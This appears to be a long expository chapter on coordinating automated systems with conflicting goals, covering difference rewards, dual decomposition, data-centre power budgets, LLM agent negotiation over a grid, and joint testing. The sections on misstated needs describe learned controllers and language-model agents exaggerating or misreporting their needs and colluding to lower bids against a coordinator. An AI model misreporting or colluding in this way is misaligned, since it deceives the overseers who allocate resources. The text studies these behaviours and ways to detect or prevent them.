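Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "attractor" for a state where the system gets stuck waiting. The error arises because the system adds up each module's best next value, even though it can take only one next action. That total is never lower than the best sum for a single action, and it is higher whenever the modules disagree about what to do next. Random choices don't solve the problem, because the combined values favour waiting.

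The error arises with Q-learning, a common method that updates an action's value by assuming that the best possible action will follow. A module that uses it assumes that the robot will next take the action that is best for that module. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that the robot actually takes next. If that action is fixing machine 1, waiting has a value of 9 for module 1 and 0 for module 2. The total of 9 is less than the 10 for fixing machine 1 now.

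Sarsa also recovers if the robot starts out waiting. Each wait leads to another, so every full update reduces the value of waiting by 10%. The sum falls from 18 to 16.2 after one update and to 9.6 after six, when the robot goes to a machine. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that modules reach the best overall behaviour when they learn with Sarsa, but not when each uses Q-learning.

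Laroche and colleagues compared ways for modules to plan in a maze game with fruit to collect and two ghosts to avoid. They gave each possible fruit position its own module. When each module planned as if it controlled the player and gave considerable weight to future rewards, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. When the modules planned using the arbitrator's actual choices, play was nearly optimal. Giving future rewards less weight also worked, but the modules then performed badly when rewards were noisy, because they could not detect distant fruit.

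The correction makes the modules less independent, because the right value for waiting depends on what the arbitrator will do next, which depends on every other module. If a company adds or updates one module, the others have to learn their values again. The guarantee of the best overall behaviour also requires each module to have access to the whole state of the system. In the maze, each module received information only about the player and its own fruit, and had to predict the arbitrator's next choice. Learning still converged in every experiment, but no proof covers modules with such partial information.

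### Rewarding each system for the difference it makes

A simpler method is to give every learner the same score for the whole system. But a learner then gets the same reward whether its action was useful, redundant or had no effect. When there are many learners, each finds it very hard to tell whether its own action helped.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, proposed what researchers now call a *difference reward*:

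reward for agent i = system's score − system's score without agent i

The second term does not depend on what agent i does, so any action that raises the agent's reward also raises the system's score. Subtracting this term also removes much of the variation that other agents cause.

McKean's delivery department saved $10,000 by its own accounts when it used trucks instead of rail, but the firm as a whole paid $10,000 more. Under a difference reward based on the firm's total costs, choosing trucks over rail would give the department a reward of −$10,000, so it would choose rail.

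Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on 168 simulated agents that each choose one night a week to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest with 6 visitors and falls as the bar gets crowded. They compared three rewards, with these typical scores after 2,000 weeks:

| Reward for each agent | Value of the whole week |
|---|---|
| Equal share of its night's value | 3.25 |
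| Value of the whole week | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | 13.05 |

Equal shares did worst because they reward agents for joining a crowd. A night with 24 visitors is worth 0.440, so each visitor receives 0.018. With one fewer visitor, the night would be worth 0.498, so each visitor's difference reward is −0.058, which encourages it to go on another night. Agents that received the value of the whole week eventually found the best arrangement, but took more than 30 times as long as those with difference rewards.

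The method requires working out what would have happened without each agent. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) explains that this takes either the complete formula for the system's score or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. Someone also has to choose a default action to replace the agent's own, such as rail for the delivery department.

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built such a simulator. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a spreading fire. After each step, the simulator replays that step without one agent's work but with the same random events, and the agent's reward is the burning it prevented. The burn score averages how long each part of the map burned, up to a cap, so lower is better:

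| Reward | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Local reward for work at the fire's edge | 24.7% |
| Team's shared reward | 26.6% |
| Credit estimated by a neural network | 27.0% |

Difference rewards outperformed each alternative in all eight pairs of training runs. The local reward also outperformed the shared one every time, although it gives credit for work near the fire even when that work saves nothing. A narrow indicator can therefore train a single-purpose system better than the organisation's true objective if that objective is too noisy to learn from.

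The neural networks that Moghaddasi checked predicted the team's total score well but gave individual actions 9 to 42 times too much credit. An operator who had no simulator and tested only the predictions of the total would miss this error.

Replay can miss a crew's contribution. If two crews wet the same burning cell, removing either one changes nothing, so both earn zero, even though the cell would have kept burning if neither had been there. The one-step replay also gives no credit for a firebreak that stops the fire later. On a real farm, nobody can replay the season without the irrigation tool, so a difference reward would have to rely on a crop model and would be only as accurate as that model.

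Researchers have begun to use the same subtraction for teams of language-model agents, as in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026). The effect of removing an agent from such a team can be ambiguous. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe part of a medical image and another combines their descriptions. When one description is missing, the change in the score depends partly on how well the combining agent handles unfamiliar, incomplete input.

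### Merging several controllers into one

An operator can also replace its separate controllers with one. In joint training, developers train the controllers together and let them share their intended actions. Sharma and colleagues point out that this requires vendors to collaborate during development, which may be unrealistic for commercial mobile networks.

Distillation avoids that collaboration by training a new controller to imitate finished ones. Erdol, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *xApp Distillation*, do it in four stages:

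1. Each vendor trains its application separately.
2. The operator runs each application alone in the network where the new controller will work, and records what it sees and does.
3. The operator trains one "student" network to reproduce the recorded decisions.
4. The student replaces the original applications.

In their simulation, the first application controlled handovers and the number of resource blocks, and the second controlled handovers and transmit power. The student controlled all three. They compared it with running both applications under a rule that picks one command or reverses a change that made things worse. They counted an outage when a user's data rate fell below a chosen level. With that level set at 10 megabits per second, the student had 83% fewer outages than jointly trained applications under that rule, or about a sixth as many. At 50 megabits per second, it had a third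 fewer than separately trained ones. Erdol, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeat the sixfold figure in the journal version of *xApp Distillation*.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about conflicting goals. The paper gives only one reward formula, the sum of the logarithms of users' data rates, so both applications apparently had the same objective and differed only in what they controlled. Much of the gain may have come from letting one controller coordinate three settings.

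When applications have opposing goals, a merged controller trained to imitate them has no objective for settling their disagreements. If one application gives a 90% probability to handing a phone over and the other gives 10%, a controller trained on equal amounts of data from both will learn about 50%. If three quarters of the data come from the first, it will learn 70%. The amount of data from each application therefore acts as an unintended weight. An operator can avoid this by training the merged controller further on an explicit shared objective, but must then choose the weights for that objective.

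Vendors' secrecy is also a bigger obstacle than the method's description suggests. Erdol and colleagues assume the buyer doesn't know the applications' internal parameters, but their training formula uses the value each application assigns to every possible action. A sealed product might output only the action it chose. They also tried distilling simple hand-written rules, but neural networks made better teachers.

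Zolghadr and colleagues object that distillation gives up the modularity of separate applications and requires retraining. When a vendor releases an update, the operator has to make new recordings and retrain the student to benefit from it. If the student makes a bad decision, there is no vendor who sold that controller to the operator. Cinemre (2025) proposes a scheduler that coordinates finished applications without retraining or joint training, so they remain replaceable.

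Merging makes most sense when one organisation owns all the controllers and rarely changes them, as with the two energy-saving programs on the server farm. It is less suitable for a network whose operator chose Open RAN to be able to swap suppliers. That operator may prefer to keep the systems separate and set a charge, like the factory's $8 per tonne.

### Who sets the weights

The $8 charge depends on whose valuation is used, so it can't be derived from measurements of the factory line alone. If the owner values avoiding a tonne at $2 and the residents downwind value it at $14, the best speed is 9 by the owner's figure and 3 by the residents'. Averaging the two figures gives a charge of $8 and a speed of 6, but it gives the owner as much weight as all the residents combined. An economist might instead add up the harm to everyone affected. If 40 residents each lose 50 cents per tonne, the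 charge would then be $20 and the line would stop.

The prices in *Agri-SCHOLAR* reflect several such decisions. The carbon price starts from a global estimate of $417 per tonne of carbon dioxide, so it counts harm to people worldwide, who bear none of the farm's costs. The fertiliser price is what farmers pay after subsidies, so government policy affects how much nitrogen the optimiser recommends. Nitrous oxide has no price, so its weight is zero. People who drink local groundwater might want a much higher charge for leached nitrogen than a grower would.

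Charan and colleagues plan to learn these prices from data. Field trials could improve estimates of how much nitrogen leaches and how it affects a river, but they could not determine how much income a grower should give up to protect people downstream.

A single total can also hide who bears the loss. In the best arrangement for the simulated bar, six nights had 6 visitors each and the remaining 132 agents crowded into the seventh. That is harmless for software agents, but a network that maximised total throughput could leave some customers with almost nothing. The logarithms in the formula that Erdol and colleagues use guard against this, because doubling one user's rate from 1 to 2 megabits per second counts as much as doubling another's from 50 to 100. An operator that adopts the formula is therefore making a choice about fairness.

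Autili and colleagues object to fixing priorities at design time. They want designers to specify instead how a system will learn people's preferences, detect disagreements and revise its decisions. This would let residents object after a factory opens. It would also make the system harder to test, because its objective could change after the tests. Groups with more time or better access could also shift the weights in their favor.

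An organisation that keeps fixed weights can at least consult people about outcomes, which are easier to judge than coefficients. For the factory line, it could offer these choices:

| Speed | Profit | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $64 | 4 tonnes |
| 6 | $84 | 6 tonnes |
| 8 | $96 | 8 tonnes |

Moving from 6 to 8 earns $12 more and emits 2 more tonnes, so anyone who prefers 8 accepts one more tonne for every extra $6 of profit.

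## Coordinating through prices, budgets and negotiation

Giving the systems a shared objective requires someone who knows every system's goal and has the authority to change it. Without such a person, a coordinator can leave the goals unchanged and put a price on whatever the systems share, give each system a budget, or have them negotiate.

### Two production lines under one cap

Suppose a factory has two lines. At speed s, line 1 earns 20s − s² dollars a day and line 2 earns 12s − s². Each emits one tonne of carbon dioxide a day per unit of speed, and together they are allowed at most 8 tonnes a day. Without the cap, they would run at their highest-earning speeds, 10 and 6, and emit 16 tonnes a day.

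An equal split of the cap gives each line 4 tonnes, and together the lines make a profit of $96. The split is wasteful because one more tonne is worth $12 to line 1 but only $4 to line 2.

*Dual decomposition* finds a better split, and the coordinator never has to see either formula. Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008), in *Notes on Decomposition Methods*, describe the procedure as a loop:

1. The coordinator announces a price per tonne.
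2. Each system picks the speed that maximises its own profit minus the charge, and reports the emissions.
3. The coordinator raises the price if the total is above the cap and lowers it if the total is below, but never sets it below zero.

In symbols, step 3 is:

new price = old price + α × (total emissions − 8)

where α is the step size. At a price of p, line 1 does best at a speed of (20 − p)/2 and line 2 at (12 − p)/2. Starting from zero with α = 0.5, the loop runs like this:

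| Round | Price | Line 1 | Line 2 | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | $4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | $6 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | $7 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Eventually | $8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

At $8, the price the loop has reached, line 1 earns $84 and line 2 earns $20, for a total of $104. One more tonne would now be worth $8 to either line, so $8 is the cap's shadow price, and no transfer between the lines can raise the total.

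The price, unlike a fixed charge, adjusts when conditions change. If line 1's profit becomes 24s − s² because its product sells for more, the price rises to $10 and the speeds settle at 7 and 1.

The same method can settle a direct conflict. Each system gets its own copy of the shared setting, and the price applies to the difference between the copies. Suppose a production tool values running a line at speed s at 20s − s² dollars, and an environmental tool counts s² dollars of damage. The production tool pays the environmental tool a price per unit of speed. At a price of zero, the production tool chooses a speed of 10 and the environmental tool chooses 0. The coordinator raises the price to $10, where both choose a speed of 5. That speed also gives the highest profit after subtracting damage. *Effective Dual Subgradient Methods Through Sequential Subgradient-Aligned Rays* (2026) uses the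 same method for any number of agents, requiring each agent's copy to match the next agent's.

### Diminishing returns and enough time

The method depends on diminishing returns. Suppose there are two copies of the plant whose half mode is not the best choice at any charge, and they share a cap of 10 tonnes. At full, each earns $100 and emits 10 tonnes. Both run at full and emit 20 tonnes when the charge is below $10 a tonne, and both switch off when it is above $10. The best plan is to run one plant at full and stop the other, but no single charge will make two identical plants do different things.

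The mathematical condition is convexity. For the quantities to settle as well as the price, each extra tonne must be worth strictly less to a system than the one before. Boyd explains in the lecture slides *Decomposition Methods* that otherwise the price can converge while supply and demand never match. Boyd suggests fixing the final allocation directly or adding a small penalty on large quantities. Only fixing the allocation would help with the two plants, and somebody would have to choose which one runs.

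Step size matters too. For the two lines, α = 1 reaches the right price in one step. With α = 2, the price goes from 0 to 16 and then alternates between 4 and 12 forever. The best step depends on the systems' formulas, which the coordinator cannot see. *Distributed Pricing-Based User Association for Downlink Heterogeneous Cellular Networks* (2014), which uses prices to assign phones to base stations, notes that a good constant step is hard to choose. Steps that shrink over time guarantee convergence but can be quite slow, and all the base stations have to update their prices together. There is plenty of time for this when setting a daily production schedule, but an xApp that must act within a fraction of a second may not have enough.

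The requests also exceed the cap in every round before the last, so the systems should exchange figures before anything in the factory moves. If time runs out, the coordinator can scale the requests down to fit the cap, as *Allocation of Fungible Resources via a Fast, Scalable Price Discovery Method* (2021) does. Scaling down after round 4 gives speeds of about 5.8 and 2.2 and a profit of $103.90.

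The coordinator can also work out the most it could lose by stopping early. At any price, the lines' profits after the charge, plus the price times the cap, add up to at least the best possible total profit. At $7 the sum is $42.25 + $6.25 + $56 = $104.50, so stopping there loses at most 60 cents. This check requires the lines to report their profits as well as their emissions.

A coordinator that cannot risk exceeding the cap can allocate tonnes directly instead of announcing prices. Each system reports how much it values one more tonne, and the coordinator moves some of the allowance to the system with the higher value. When each system starts with 4 tonnes, they report $12 and $4. Moving one tonne raises the total profit from $96 to $102, and moving another half tonne raises it to $103.50. The total allocation stays within the cap at every step. Boyd and colleagues recommend this version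 when the systems share only a few quantities.

### Power budgets in a data centre

Many organisations skip the price and simply pass budgets down a hierarchy. Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues (2008), in *No “Power” Struggles*, studied five kinds of power controller that data centres could already buy:

| Controller | What it does | Acts every |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency controller | Slows a server's processor when there is little work | 1 step |
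| Server manager | Keeps one server under a power cap | 5 steps |
| Enclosure manager | Divides a budget among the servers in one chassis | 25 steps |
| Group manager | Divides a budget among chassis and servers | 50 steps |
| Virtual machine controller | Packs work onto fewer servers and switches off the rest | 500 steps |

The efficiency controller and the server manager conflict directly because both set the processor's speed. If the efficiency controller overwrites the server manager's command, the server can exceed its cap for long enough to overheat. When a cap slows a server, the virtual machine controller may treat the lower activity as spare capacity and assign it more work, which can cause a runaway loop.

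Raghavendra and colleagues connected the controllers so that each one adjusts the target of the one below it. The server manager no longer changes the processor's speed directly, so only the efficiency controller sets it. When a server draws too much power, the server manager raises the efficiency controller's target for how busy the processor should be, and the efficiency controller meets that target by slowing the processor. The virtual machine controller also receives the budgets, along with reports of any breaches.

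Each server obeys the lower of two caps, its own fixed one and its share of the budget from above:

server's cap = min(fixed cap, enclosure's budget × server's last use / enclosure's last use)

Suppose three servers drew 100, 60 and 40 watts in the last interval and the enclosure's new budget is 180 watts. Their shares are 90, 54 and 36 watts. If the first server has a fixed cap of 85 watts, it gets 85, and the other 5 watts go unused until the next interval. (The figures are invented.)

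The researchers simulated the controllers, with and without the connections, on activity records from 180 servers at nine businesses. They compared the results with a data centre that had no power management. The standard caps were 10% below the maximum for a server, 15% for an enclosure and 20% for the whole group. The tight caps were 10 percentage points lower at each level.

| Servers and caps | Controllers | Power saved | Performance lost | Server cap violations |
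|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade servers, standard | Coordinated | 64% | 3% | 5% |
| | Uncoordinated | 72% | 12% | 8% |
| Blade servers, tight | Coordinated | 46% | 2% | 2% |
| | Uncoordinated | 73% | 13% | 28% |
| Larger servers, standard | Coordinated | 57% | 6% | 7% |
| | Uncoordinated | 63% | 19% | 1% |

(The paper's text gives 7% for the violations in the second row.) The uncoordinated controllers saved more power in every case, but customers' work suffered. The larger servers exceeded their caps more often with coordination than without it. The case for coordination is strongest under tight caps, where blade servers had fourteen times as many violations without it.

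When the researchers removed only the connection that gave the virtual machine controller information about the budgets, violations on the blade servers rose from 5% to 23%.

The simulation used linear models of power and performance, and it dropped any work that a slowed server could not finish instead of queuing it. But a small physical test supports the main warning. On one real server under sustained heavy load, the efficiency controller and the server manager ran without coordination until the machine overheated and its thermal protection took over.

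Raghavendra and colleagues judged a single central controller impractical, partly because the products come from several vendors. Their approach needs only small changes to each product. Even so, *Dynamo*, Facebook's later paper on managing power across a whole data centre, observes that few earlier studies had coordinated every level.

Dividing a budget by past use is quick but does not find the most valuable split. The two production lines would have emitted 10 and 6 tonnes without a cap, so the rule gives them 5 and 3 tonnes of the 8-tonne cap. Their profit is then $102, compared with $96 under an equal split and $104 under a price. The rule also rewards waste, because a system that used more in the last interval gets more in the next. One search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, for example 80% of the time, and some users ran empty loops to reach the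 threshold.

### A cost agent and a resilience agent bargain over a power grid

Prices and budgets need numbers, but some systems can express their goals only in words. Language-model agents can bargain in words, and Anthropic's coding agents arranged truces without a set procedure. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents do better with or without a set procedure.

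The researchers simulated a local electricity network with two diesel generators, three solar plants and two batteries. A cost application was meant to run the diesels and discharge the batteries whenever grid power was expensive. A resilience application was meant to save fuel and keep the batteries full in case of an outage. Each application had an agent built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which used the application as a tool and did not have to reveal the application's formula. A second tool let the agent choose how far to move towards the latest compromise and calculated the least damaging way to move that far.

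All the tests used one evening hour, with the batteries half full. The opening positions were far apart:

| | Diesel generators | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Cost agent | 600 kW | Discharge at 337.5 kW |
| Resilience agent | Off | Charge at 337.5 kW |
| Midpoint | 300 kW | Idle |

Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each of three methods. In direct bargaining, the two agents exchanged offers. In the second method, a mediator agent collected their proposals and sent back compromises. The third replaced the mediator with a fixed formula, which takes a weighted average of the proposals:

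compromise = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Here x is an agent's list of proposed settings. The weights start at 1, and after that each agent's weight is:

w = distance from its opening proposal to the last compromise / distance from its present proposal to the last compromise

An agent that has halved its distance to the compromise therefore has a weight of 2. If an agent accepts the compromise exactly, its weight becomes infinite and the process ends there.

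A simplified version with round numbers shows how the formula gives more weight to an agent that compromises. In hundreds of kilowatts, the cost agent first proposes 6 of diesel and 3 of battery discharge, and the resilience agent proposes 0 and −3. The midpoint is 3 and 0. The cost agent then halves its diesel request, moving to 3 and 3, while the resilience agent keeps its proposal. The cost agent's distance from the midpoint falls from 4.24 to 3, so its weight rises to 1.41. The new compromise is about 1.8 of diesel and 0.5 of discharge. With equal weights it would have been 1.5 and 0, so the added weight moved both settings toward what the cost agent wanted.

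If the resilience agent also concedes, by agreeing to leave the batteries idle, the compromise becomes 1.5 of diesel and 1.5 of discharge. Each agent gives way on one setting and gains on the other.

The reward disappears when two agents contest only one setting. Suppose they open at 10 and −10, then move to 5 and −8. Their weights are 2 and 1.25, and since 2 × 5 equals 1.25 × 8, the compromise stays at zero. However much an agent concedes, its higher weight exactly offsets the move, so the formula is useful only when the agents have several settings to trade.

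The researchers scored each outcome from 0, the worst for an agent, to 1, the best. The averages were:

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bargaining | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening positions | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat the midpoint for both agents, though the mediator only barely beat it for the cost agent. The outcomes tended to use little diesel and discharge the batteries modestly. In one direct negotiation, the agents agreed after five rounds to leave the diesels off and discharge the batteries at 235 kW in total. The mediator took nine rounds in the trial that the researchers examined.

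In the formula trial examined, the agents did not agree within the ten-round limit. The resilience agent had cut its flexibility from 0.3 to 0.02 because it would not switch from charging the batteries to discharging them. The last weighted average then took effect by default.

Direct bargaining reached the Pareto front, but its results varied widely between trials and often favoured one agent. More structure made the results more consistent and the two agents' losses more equal, but some outcomes fell short of the front. This is likely because agents that bargain directly can swap diesel for battery power in one offer, whereas averaging pulls every setting towards the middle.

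Poudel and colleagues judged fairness by individual trials, so the mediator's gain in fairness does not show in the average scores. The agents' averages differ by 0.07 under direct bargaining and by 0.12 under the mediator. A trial that favours the cost agent and one that favours the resilience agent are both unfair, but they cancel out in the average. Direct bargaining may therefore suit a decision made every hour, since gains and losses can even out over time. Consistency matters more for a decision made once, such as how much fuel to hold before a storm.

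The experiment covered one simulated hour with invented demand and prices, two agents and one model, so it cannot establish how general the pattern is. The wording of the instructions probably affects the results too. For mediated talks, the cost agent was told that flexible agents would get more weight and that it would "not be considered in the future" if there was no agreement within ten rounds. The researchers expect that different prompts or a better procedure could recover some of the lost efficiency. An operator who has both formulas does not need to negotiate, because an optimiser can compute the Pareto front directly, as Poudel and colleagues did to judge the results.

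### Systems that misstate their needs

All of these methods rely on what the systems report. On the two production lines, line 1's system can benefit from a false report. It benefits from exaggerating its needs if the price is only a signal that line 1 doesn't actually pay, but from understating them to lower the price if the charge comes out of line 1's profit.

| What line 1 reports | Price | Speeds | Total profit | Line 1's profit, no charge | Line 1's profit after the charge |
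|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, 20s − s² | $8 | 6 and 2 | $104 | $84 | $36 |
| Too much, 28s − s² | $12 | 8 and 0 | $96 | $96 | $0 |
| Too little, 12s − s² | $4 | 4 and 4 | $96 | $64 | $48 |

Line 1 gains $12 in either case by telling the right lie, and the factory loses $8. Charging real money therefore stops exaggeration but encourages understatement.

*A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms* (Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort, 2013) gives a similar example in which two agents are paid to share one unit of work. If both reply honestly, they split it equally. An agent that knows how the price responds does only a third of the work, which drives up the rate of pay. Its net gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6, while the total cost of the work rises by 11%. *Incentivizing Truth-Telling in MPC-based Load Frequency Control* (2016) describes the same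 incentive for a power station that reports its costs to the grid operator.

In one related scheme, users bid money for a shared link and receive capacity in proportion to their bids. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* proves that when users anticipate their effect on the price, the total benefit is still at least three quarters of the maximum.

Nogueira, Bourdais and Guéguen (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Corrupted Information in Distributed Model Predictive Control*, simulated a lie and a way to catch it. Four rooms share 4 kilowatts of heating, which is too little to warm them all to their targets. A coordinator hands out power, and each room's controller reports how much it would value more. In one run, room I's controller multiplied its reports by four. These are the resulting costs, which combine discomfort and energy use:

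| | Room I | Room II | Room III | Room IV | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 103 | 73 | 100 | 132 | 408 |
| Room I exaggerates | 64 | 91 | 123 | 154 | 442 |
| Exaggeration corrected | 104 | 73 | 101 | 131 | 409 |

(The four costs in the second row add up to 432, so one of the published figures must be wrong. The total rises either way.)

To detect the lie, the coordinator offers each room's controller a series of random amounts of power and records the replies. An honest reply falls along a straight line as the offer grows, and the slope depends only on the room's physics and the controller's fixed weights. Multiplying every reply by four also multiplies the slope by four. The coordinator compares the slope with a trusted record and, if the two differ, works out what the honest replies would have been.

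The method catches this kind of exaggeration, but not exaggeration that leaves the slope unchanged. If room I's controller replied as if its target were 24 degrees instead of 20, all its replies would rise by the same amount and the slope would stay the same. In the two-line example, reporting 28s − s² instead of 20s − s² would go undetected for the same reason. To detect such exaggeration, the coordinator would need separate evidence, such as the room's actual target or the line's sales records.

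An agent can exploit the power-grid formula even more simply. Suppose two agents disagree over one setting, and their true preferences are 10 and −10. If the first agent opens by asking for 30, the first compromise is the average of 30 and −10, which is 10. That agent then "concedes" to 10, receives infinite weight and gets what it wanted. Poudel and colleagues did not test this. They told their agents to open with their true best settings, and for the diesels and batteries those settings were already at the equipment's limits, so the agents had no room to exaggerate.

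A conventional optimiser replies with whatever its formula produces, so it misstates its needs only if its developer designs it to. A learned controller that keeps training while a coordinator responds to it could learn to exaggerate its needs without anyone intending it, because doing so would increase its reward.

Language-model agents can already find some of these lies. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents rank possible partners under several matching rules. One was the Boston mechanism, which satisfies first choices before all others and so rewards anyone who claims to prefer a partner they are likely to get. Agents that misreported their preferences under this rule got better partners. Under another rule that can also be manipulated but is harder to exploit, misreporting often left them worse off.

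Agents can also distort a price together. In Yao, Chen and Zhang's *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents built on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. When told to maximise only the current round's profit, two agents each bid 0.5 and made a profit of 0.5. Another version of the prompt explained that if everyone cut their bids by the same factor, they would keep the same shares and pay less. With that prompt, the agents lowered their bids over repeated rounds. If both bid 0.1, each would make a profit of 0.9.

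Yao and colleagues call this cooperation, which it is for the bidders, but it is closer to collusion for a coordinator that uses bids to learn who needs the resource most. If bidders with different needs settled on equal low bids, they would get equal shares. In the example of the two production lines, that would mean $96 instead of $104. The agents did not reach this kind of result when they could see only the total of all bids, so a coordinator might discourage it by keeping individual bids private.

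### Payments that make honesty pay

A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if each system does best by reporting truthfully. The best-known example, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges each system for the loss its presence causes the others.

Without line 1, line 2 would run at 6 and earn $36. If line 1 reports its needs truthfully, line 2 earns $20, so line 1 pays the $16 difference and keeps $84 − $16 = $68. If line 1 exaggerates its needs, line 2 stops, so line 1 earns $96 but pays $36. If line 1 understates its needs, it earns $64 and pays $4. Either false report leaves it with $60, $8 less than a truthful one.

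The $8 is exactly what the factory loses from the lie. Line 1 keeps the two lines' combined profit minus $36, and its reports can't change the $36, so it does best when the combined profit is highest. This applies the idea behind the difference reward as a charge instead of a training signal.

Securing honesty in this way has drawbacks. The coordinator has to know how much each system values its outcome, so the systems lose much of the privacy they would have under a simple price. It also has to solve the whole problem again with each system left out in turn, so 20 systems require 21 optimisations instead of one. Tanaka and colleagues avoid re-solving the problem by charging each agent the full cost borne by all the others, but an agent's payment can then be far larger than the harm it causes.

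Stopping early weakens the guarantee. Tanaka and colleagues prove that if the coordinator stops within a certain distance of the best total, an agent can gain at most that distance by deviating. A smaller distance leaves less to gain from deviating but takes more rounds to reach.

The guarantee also covers only each system's own result, so a lie by one system can still raise their combined result. Suppose line 2 reports 8s − s² instead of its true 12s − s². The speeds become 7 and 1, and line 1's payment falls from $16 to $9. Line 1 ends up with $82 instead of $68, and line 2 with $6 instead of $8. If one vendor supplied both controllers and took a share of both lines' results, it would gain from this lie.

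An operator usually cannot get honesty without payments either. Tanaka and colleagues cite a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite which implies that, without payments, only quite trivial decision rules make truthfulness the best policy in general. The payment also has to count in the system's objective. A bill sent to its department does not affect the objective of a language-model agent told only to keep the batteries full. Even an agent whose objective includes the bill has to work out that honesty is the cheapest policy. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests agents under such payments with and without a tool that calculates the payoff from each possible report.

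A company that owns all its systems can often use cheaper safeguards than VCG payments. It can read the objectives of its conventional optimisers, compare reported needs with meter readings and sales records, and forbid its suppliers from training controllers against the coordinator. VCG payments are more useful between separate firms, such as power station operators on a shared grid, which already pay one another and have good reasons to keep their costs secret.

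## Testing the systems together, and who has to do it

After coordinating its systems, an operator still has to test whether they work together. Vendors' results can't show this, because each vendor normally tests its product alone. *Towards efficient conflict mitigation in the converged 6G Open RAN control plane* (2024) observes that developers had until then built and validated each xApp in isolation. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues, checks on each component cannot replace a check on the whole.

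### A two-by-two test

The simplest joint test runs two tools in all four on/off combinations and gives each combination one system-wide score. Suppose a factory gets these results (the figures are invented):

| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 100 | 106 |
| A on | 108 | 103 |

Alone, A adds 8 points and B adds 6. If neither tool affected the other, the pair would score 114. The *interaction* is the difference between the actual score and that sum:

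interaction = both − A alone − B alone + neither = 103 − 108 − 106 + 100 = −11

Tool B adds 6 points when tool A is off and takes away 5 when A is on. Both vendors' claims are true, and a factory that installed both tools at once would still gain 3 points. Only the two-by-two test shows that the factory would gain 8 with B switched off.

Two tools can have a negative interaction without conflicting. If both cut the same waste, the second has less left to cut. If the pair had scored 110, the interaction would have been −4, but running both would still have been the best choice. A combined score below the better tool's score alone is stronger evidence that one tool is undoing the other's work.

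Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects. Suppose the factory runs each combination for 25 days, in random order, and daily scores have a standard deviation of 10. Each of the four averages then has a standard error of 10/√25 = 2 points. The interaction is calculated from all four averages, so its standard error is √(4 × 2²) = 4, and an interaction of −11 is probably not due to chance. With only 5 days per combination, the standard error would be about 9, and −11 could easily be due to chance. The same 100 days of data give A's average effect with a standard error of 2, so detecting an interaction takes four times as much data as detecting an average effect of the same size.

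A farm would need many plots for such a test. It could not switch tools on and off in the same plot during a season, because nitrogen from one period stays in the soil for the next.

### One score for the whole

The test needs a score that reflects what the organisation wants from all its systems together. Companies that run online experiments call this the *overall evaluation criterion*. They choose it before the test and use it to decide which version is better. It may be one indicator or a weighted combination of several, in which case the company has to choose the weights, as with any shared objective. Companies usually add guardrails, which are indicators such as page-loading time that must not get worse.

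In 2012, Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described how a poor criterion can make a harmful change look like an improvement. A bug in the search engine Bing showed some users very bad results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Kohavi and colleagues recommended counting how often users come back, since people who find what they want quickly tend to return.

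A criterion for a factory or network should similarly measure the final result. If the factory's score were the sum of the tools' own indicators, a tool could raise that score while making the factory less profitable, as McKean's delivery department did.

### Choosing which combinations to test

Ten tools form 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on/off combinations. A two-by-two test of every pair needs 56 of these combinations: one with everything off, ten with one tool on and 45 with two on. Testing each one for 25 days would take almost four years.

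Software testers use a shortcut that needs only six combinations. They leave all ten tools off in the first, then turn each tool on in three of the other five, without using the same three combinations for any two tools. Any two sets of three out of five overlap, so every pair of tools runs together. Every pair is also tested with both tools off and with each one on while the other is off. This can quickly reveal crashes and other obvious failures, but it cannot measure each pair's interaction because six tools are on in each of the last five combinations.

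Pairwise tests can also miss conflicts that arise only when three tools run together. If a factory may draw at most 100 kilowatts and three machines each need 40, any two can run at once but all three cannot.

Since no operator can test everything, it has to combine cheaper methods:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test only pairs that share a link in the conflict graph | Interactions along known links | Links that nobody recorded |
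| Run many combinations in a simulator | Large interactions, without harm to the real system | Effects missing from the model |
| Staged release at a few sites first | A new tool's effect alongside the tools already there | Problems that appear only when every site has it |
| Leave some sites without any of the tools | The total effect of all the tools | Which tool or pair is responsible |

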